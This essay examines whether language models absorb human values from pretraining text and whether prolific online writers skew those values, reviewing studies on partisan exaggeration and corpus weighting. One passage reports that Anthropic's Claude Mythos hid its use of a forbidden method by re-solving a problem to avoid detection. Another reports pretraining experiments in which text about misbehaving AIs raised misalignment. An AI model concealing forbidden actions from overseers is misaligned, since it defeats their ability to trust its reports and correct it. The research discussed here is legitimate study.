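In the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error, pursuing a goal its designers had specified. AlphaGo Zero mastered the board game Go this way, by playing millions of games against itself, which could not have taught it what people care about. *No, alignment isn't solved*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, describes how language models changed this outlook. The safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso told the site that a model pretrained on human data "understands human values fairly innately now". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, has written that models inherit "a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

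Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* argues that to predict how a conversation will continue, a model has to learn that a promise binds the person who makes it, and that someone who makes an excuse is admitting they broke a rule. The essay concludes that "values are absorbed from the human textual record". On this view, post-training mostly brings out behaviour that the model can already produce, so a developer who wants a helpful model can rely on the many examples of help in the corpus.

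The essay cites a study of how well models predicted thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people can return favours or retaliate, base models predicted better than post-trained ones by a ratio of nearly 10 to 1. Post-trained models did better in games with a single round. Pretraining therefore seems to teach models much about how people actually treat each other, and post-training seems to hide some of it.

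Supporters differ in how confident they are. John Wentworth's early post *Alignment By Default* put the chance of the good outcome at about 10%, while Garriga-Alonso describes himself as "fairly convinced" in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*. The researchers who disagreed with him in Transformer's article mostly doubted that current methods would work on systems far more capable than people, which is a separate problem from whose values the text contains.

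### The objection

The case against calling these values human has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model learns values from text, so the text has to stand in for people.
2. A few people write most of the text.
3. Those few people hold unusual values.
4. The values a model learns are therefore those of a small and unusual group.

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) made an early and influential argument of this kind, that large collections of internet text "overrepresent hegemonic viewpoints", the views of groups that already dominate society. It cited surveys in which 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29, and at most 15% of Wikipedia's editors were women or girls. Moderation can add to the imbalance. On Twitter, for example, accounts that received death threats were more likely to be suspended than accounts that sent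 them.

A 2018 Reddit essay, "Most of What You Read on the Internet is Written by Insane People", is about how much people write rather than which groups they belong to. A long extract in *Who Writes what you Read on the Internet* (2018) describes an Amazon reviewer who averaged eight reviews a day for seven years and a Wikipedia editor who averaged 385 edits a day. The essay concludes that "those people clearly differ from the general population in important ways".

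"Insane" is a joke here, and the extract gives no evidence about what either person believes. Reviewing eight books a day is very unusual, but the reviewer's morals could be ordinary. The number of edits is also less extreme than it sounds. A reader of the extract replied that most Wikipedia edits are tiny, and that 360 edits of ten seconds each take only an hour.

If Bender and colleagues are right, models should err towards the views of dominant groups, whereas if the Reddit essay is right, they should err towards the views of enthusiasts, who may not belong to any dominant group. A retired conspiracy theorist who posts all day, for example, writes a lot but holds views that are far from dominant. Both errors could occur in the same corpus.

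### How well the premises hold up

Other people's writing can represent some people who never write. Journalists quote them, novelists describe people like them, and pollsters publish their opinions. A model can therefore learn from a survey report what lurkers think about immigration, but only in a professional's words and only on the questions the pollster chose to ask.

There is good evidence that a few people write most of the text on many individual sites, but no one seems to have measured whether this is true of a whole web corpus. Forums supply only a small part of such a corpus, and much of the rest comes from bloggers, journalists and companies. The people who write this text are also a minority of the population, but a different one from the people who argue on forums, and many of them write under an editor or a code of conduct.

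Whether prolific writers hold unusual values depends on the value. Americans who post a lot about politics have stronger partisan feelings than other people, but they probably agree with most people that stealing from a neighbour is wrong. Suppose that 97% of prolific posters and 99% of other people think so, and that their writing reflects this. Between 97% and 99% of the text about such theft would then condemn it, however much the prolific posters wrote. When nearly everyone shares a norm, prolific posters can't differ much from other people, so unequal writing can't much change how often text supports the norm.

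Everyday norms also matter more for safety than opinions about tax. If an AI system deleted a customer's files and lied about it, Democrats and Republicans would both object. But people who share a norm can disagree about what it covers. Nearly everyone opposes stealing, but people disagree about whether that includes downloading a film without paying. Prolific posters could have much more influence on what a model learns about questions like this than on whether it learns the norm itself. No survey seems to have compared prolific posters' everyday norms with those of lurkers, so the claim that the two groups agree is plausible but untested.

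People can also write a lot because they know a lot. The experienced quitters at StopSmokingCenter had been through what the newcomers were asking about, so their posts are good for a model to learn from. But you can't tell knowledge from zeal by volume alone. Someone with 5,000 posts about vaccines could be an immunologist or a campaigner who believes vaccines are a conspiracy.

### Knowing a value and acting on it

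Even if prolific posters hold unusual values, a model that learns those values won't necessarily adopt them. When someone posts an insult and three people tell them to stop, a model trained on the thread learns to predict the objections as well as the insult, so it may learn that people dislike hostility. Cosmos Institute similarly argues that from millions of posts like "taxes are dumb", a model learns both that people often dislike taxes and how others respond to that complaint.

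This works only if the objections are in the text. In the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues, people who found a discussion toxic were more likely to stay silent. The most hostile forums may therefore contain the fewest objections, because the people who would have objected have left. Moderators can also remove an insult without leaving a written objection.

The gap between knowing and acting also weakens the hopeful argument. Training tends to correct a model's false beliefs about astronomy because they make its predictions worse. But a model that can describe kindness perfectly without acting kindly may predict text just as well as one that does act kindly. Cosmos Institute compares such a model to an actor who plays saints and villains equally well, and accepts that this skill doesn't make the actor a saint.

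In rare cases, Anthropic's Claude Mythos, announced in April 2026, reached an answer by a method it had been told not to use, then solved the problem again by a permitted method to avoid detection. The cover-up makes sense only if the model had learned that the first method was forbidden.

The amount of text on a subject can affect what a model does as well as what it knows. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on varying amounts of text about how AI systems behave. More text about AIs behaving badly made the models misbehave more, while more text about AIs behaving well cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced these effects but did not remove them. The experiment did not vary who wrote the text, but it undermines the idea that post-training alone determines which behaviours a model shows, because the proportions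 of different kinds of text in the training data also mattered.

### How models estimate what other people think

A model also learns how common a view is from how often the view appears in text, and it can get this wrong even if it has learned the right norms. If a few hundred people write most of the insults aimed at Republicans, the text may give little sign of how few they are. Participants in Lee and colleagues' surveys made a similar mistake when they overestimated the number of toxic Reddit accounts. A model could learn that insults are rude and still overestimate how many Democrats hate Republicans.

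There is some evidence that models exaggerate the distance between the parties. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics*, asked six models to place each party on ten policy questions, most with a scale from 1 to 7. They compared the answers with where each party's supporters had placed themselves in the American National Election Studies, and with other people's guesses about the parties. They measured exaggeration with a number, k:

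estimate for Republicans = R + k × (R − D)

R and D are the average positions of Republican and Democratic supporters. An estimate is accurate when k is 0, and a larger k places Republicans further from Democrats. On average, k was 0.44 for people and between 0.59 and 1.66 for the models. If Republicans averaged 5 and Democrats 3, people would place Republicans at about 5.9. GPT-4, which had a k of 0.89, would place them at about 6.8.

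Some of what looks like exaggeration may be accurate. The models placed "the Republican Party", while the supporters placed themselves, and a party's politicians can hold stronger positions than its voters. k also varied widely between questions, and all six models are now old.

More recent work shows how much the prompt matters. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) wrote personas based on real survey respondents and had models answer as those people. If a respondent had rated a politician or group at 90 or more out of 100, the persona included a statement such as "You love scientists". If the rating was 10 or less, it included a statement of hatred. With these full personas, models overstated the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties by 15 points. Removing the love and hate statements brought the gap into line with the survey,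 and removing the person's party and vote as well made it too small.

Other answers stayed extreme for longer. With the full personas, every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. This changed only when the researchers removed the statement of party identity. The survey had no matching question, but real voters are very unlikely to be unanimous.

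Michailidis and colleagues suggest that personas give politics too much weight. A survey records a person's position on an issue but not necessarily how much they care about it, and a persona turns every answer into an instruction to the model. Someone who rarely thinks about politics is then portrayed as a person defined by it, closer to a heavy political poster than to a typical voter. Such a prompt might also make a model draw more on text by heavy posters, although the study did not test this.

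Other studies have found similar caricatures:

- *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) found that giving a model more information about a real social media user made its imitation more consistent with that user's politics but also more extreme. The effect was stronger for right-leaning users.
- Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, asked an early Anthropic model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, but only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer.
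- *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) had models simulate who is in contact with whom. Some separated Democrats from Republicans more than a survey did, while others mainly underestimated how much contact people have with Republicans.

The best evidence on the other side comes from asking a model about a whole group. *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses* (Gong, Sanders and Schneier, 2026) used 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. When GPT-4o mini played an individual member of a group 20 times, it often gave the same answer every time, and the standard deviation of its answers was 0.423 too low on average. When it instead estimated what percentage of the group would give each answer, the standard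 deviation was only 0.042 too high.

GPT-4o mini had therefore learned roughly how divided each group was, even though its role-played answers didn't show the division. It may have learned this from published polls, possibly including the survey itself, which came out before the model's training data ended. Its direct estimates still missed a group's average answer by about 15% of the answer scale. The errors were smallest for moderates and largest for conservatives.

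Models can also be wrong about which side is more popular. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared models' estimates with polls from the 2024 US presidential election. Many models estimated that 60% to 80% or more of voters viewed Kamala Harris favourably, although the polls were nearly even. Their errors about Donald Trump were smaller, at 5 to 10 points, and varied in direction. The paper suggests that the models may be reproducing skewed training data. If so, X is an unlikely source of the skew, because its political posts leaned modestly Republican that year.

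None of these studies varied how much text prolific posters contributed, so they don't show that posting volume causes the errors. Ordinary people make similar mistakes. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (2025) describes surveys in which partisans exaggerated the other side's hostility and its willingness to subvert democracy. If most writers hold these exaggerated beliefs, a model would learn them even if everyone wrote the same amount.

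A model that exaggerates people's views can still be more accurate about them than the person using it. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) surveyed 500 partisans and found that Democrats greatly underestimated how much Republicans cared about buying environmentally friendly products. Chatbots representing the two parties expressed more extreme views than real partisans, but the Republican chatbot was still closer to Republicans' actual views than the Democrats' guesses were.

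### Accuracy and fairness

One objection to weighting people by how much they write is that it gives an inaccurate picture of what people value. Another is that it is unfair, because posting more doesn't obviously entitle anyone to more influence. A method that corrected the inaccuracy could still be unfair.

In the car-ban example, where ten of the forum's 100 users wrote 80% of the text, the ban had the support of 24% of users but 52% of the text. A developer who knew this from a survey could give each post in favour a lower weight, k, chosen so that

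0.52k / (0.52k + 0.48) = 0.24

The solution is about 0.29, so each post in favour of the ban would count a little under a third as much as a post against. The text would then represent the users' opinions accurately. But the ten prolific users would still supply 73% of the weighted text, and six of them would supply 92% of the text in favour. If those six wanted to punish drivers, and the other 18 supporters wanted their children to be able to cycle to school, a model would mostly learn the argument for punishing drivers.

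A corpus can also be accurate by luck. If the ten prolific users happened to agree with the other 90, the text would need no correction, but the ten would still have far more influence. If the ten changed their minds, up to 80% of future posts would be affected, compared with up to 20% if all the others did.

Giving every author the same weight would still leave out lurkers, who read but don't post. The result would be accurate only if lurkers thought like the people who post. Equal weights aren't always fair either. Most people would want a model to learn what it is like to live with narcolepsy more from those who have it than from those who don't.

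It is also unclear which population a model should match. Durmus and colleagues asked their model whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. It gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. No single number could match both countries. An average that counted every person equally would depend heavily on India and China, and one that counted every country equally would give Iceland as much weight as India. Better data can make either average more precise without showing which one to use.

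Santurkar and colleagues add that matching the views of the US population exactly may not be desirable, because it could reproduce racist views. A developer who knew exactly what people believed would still have to decide how the model should use that information. On the car-ban forum, a model could always recommend against the ban, as 76% of users would, or it could explain both sides to everyone who asked. Both approaches are consistent with the survey, but supporters of the ban would have good reason to consider only the second fair.
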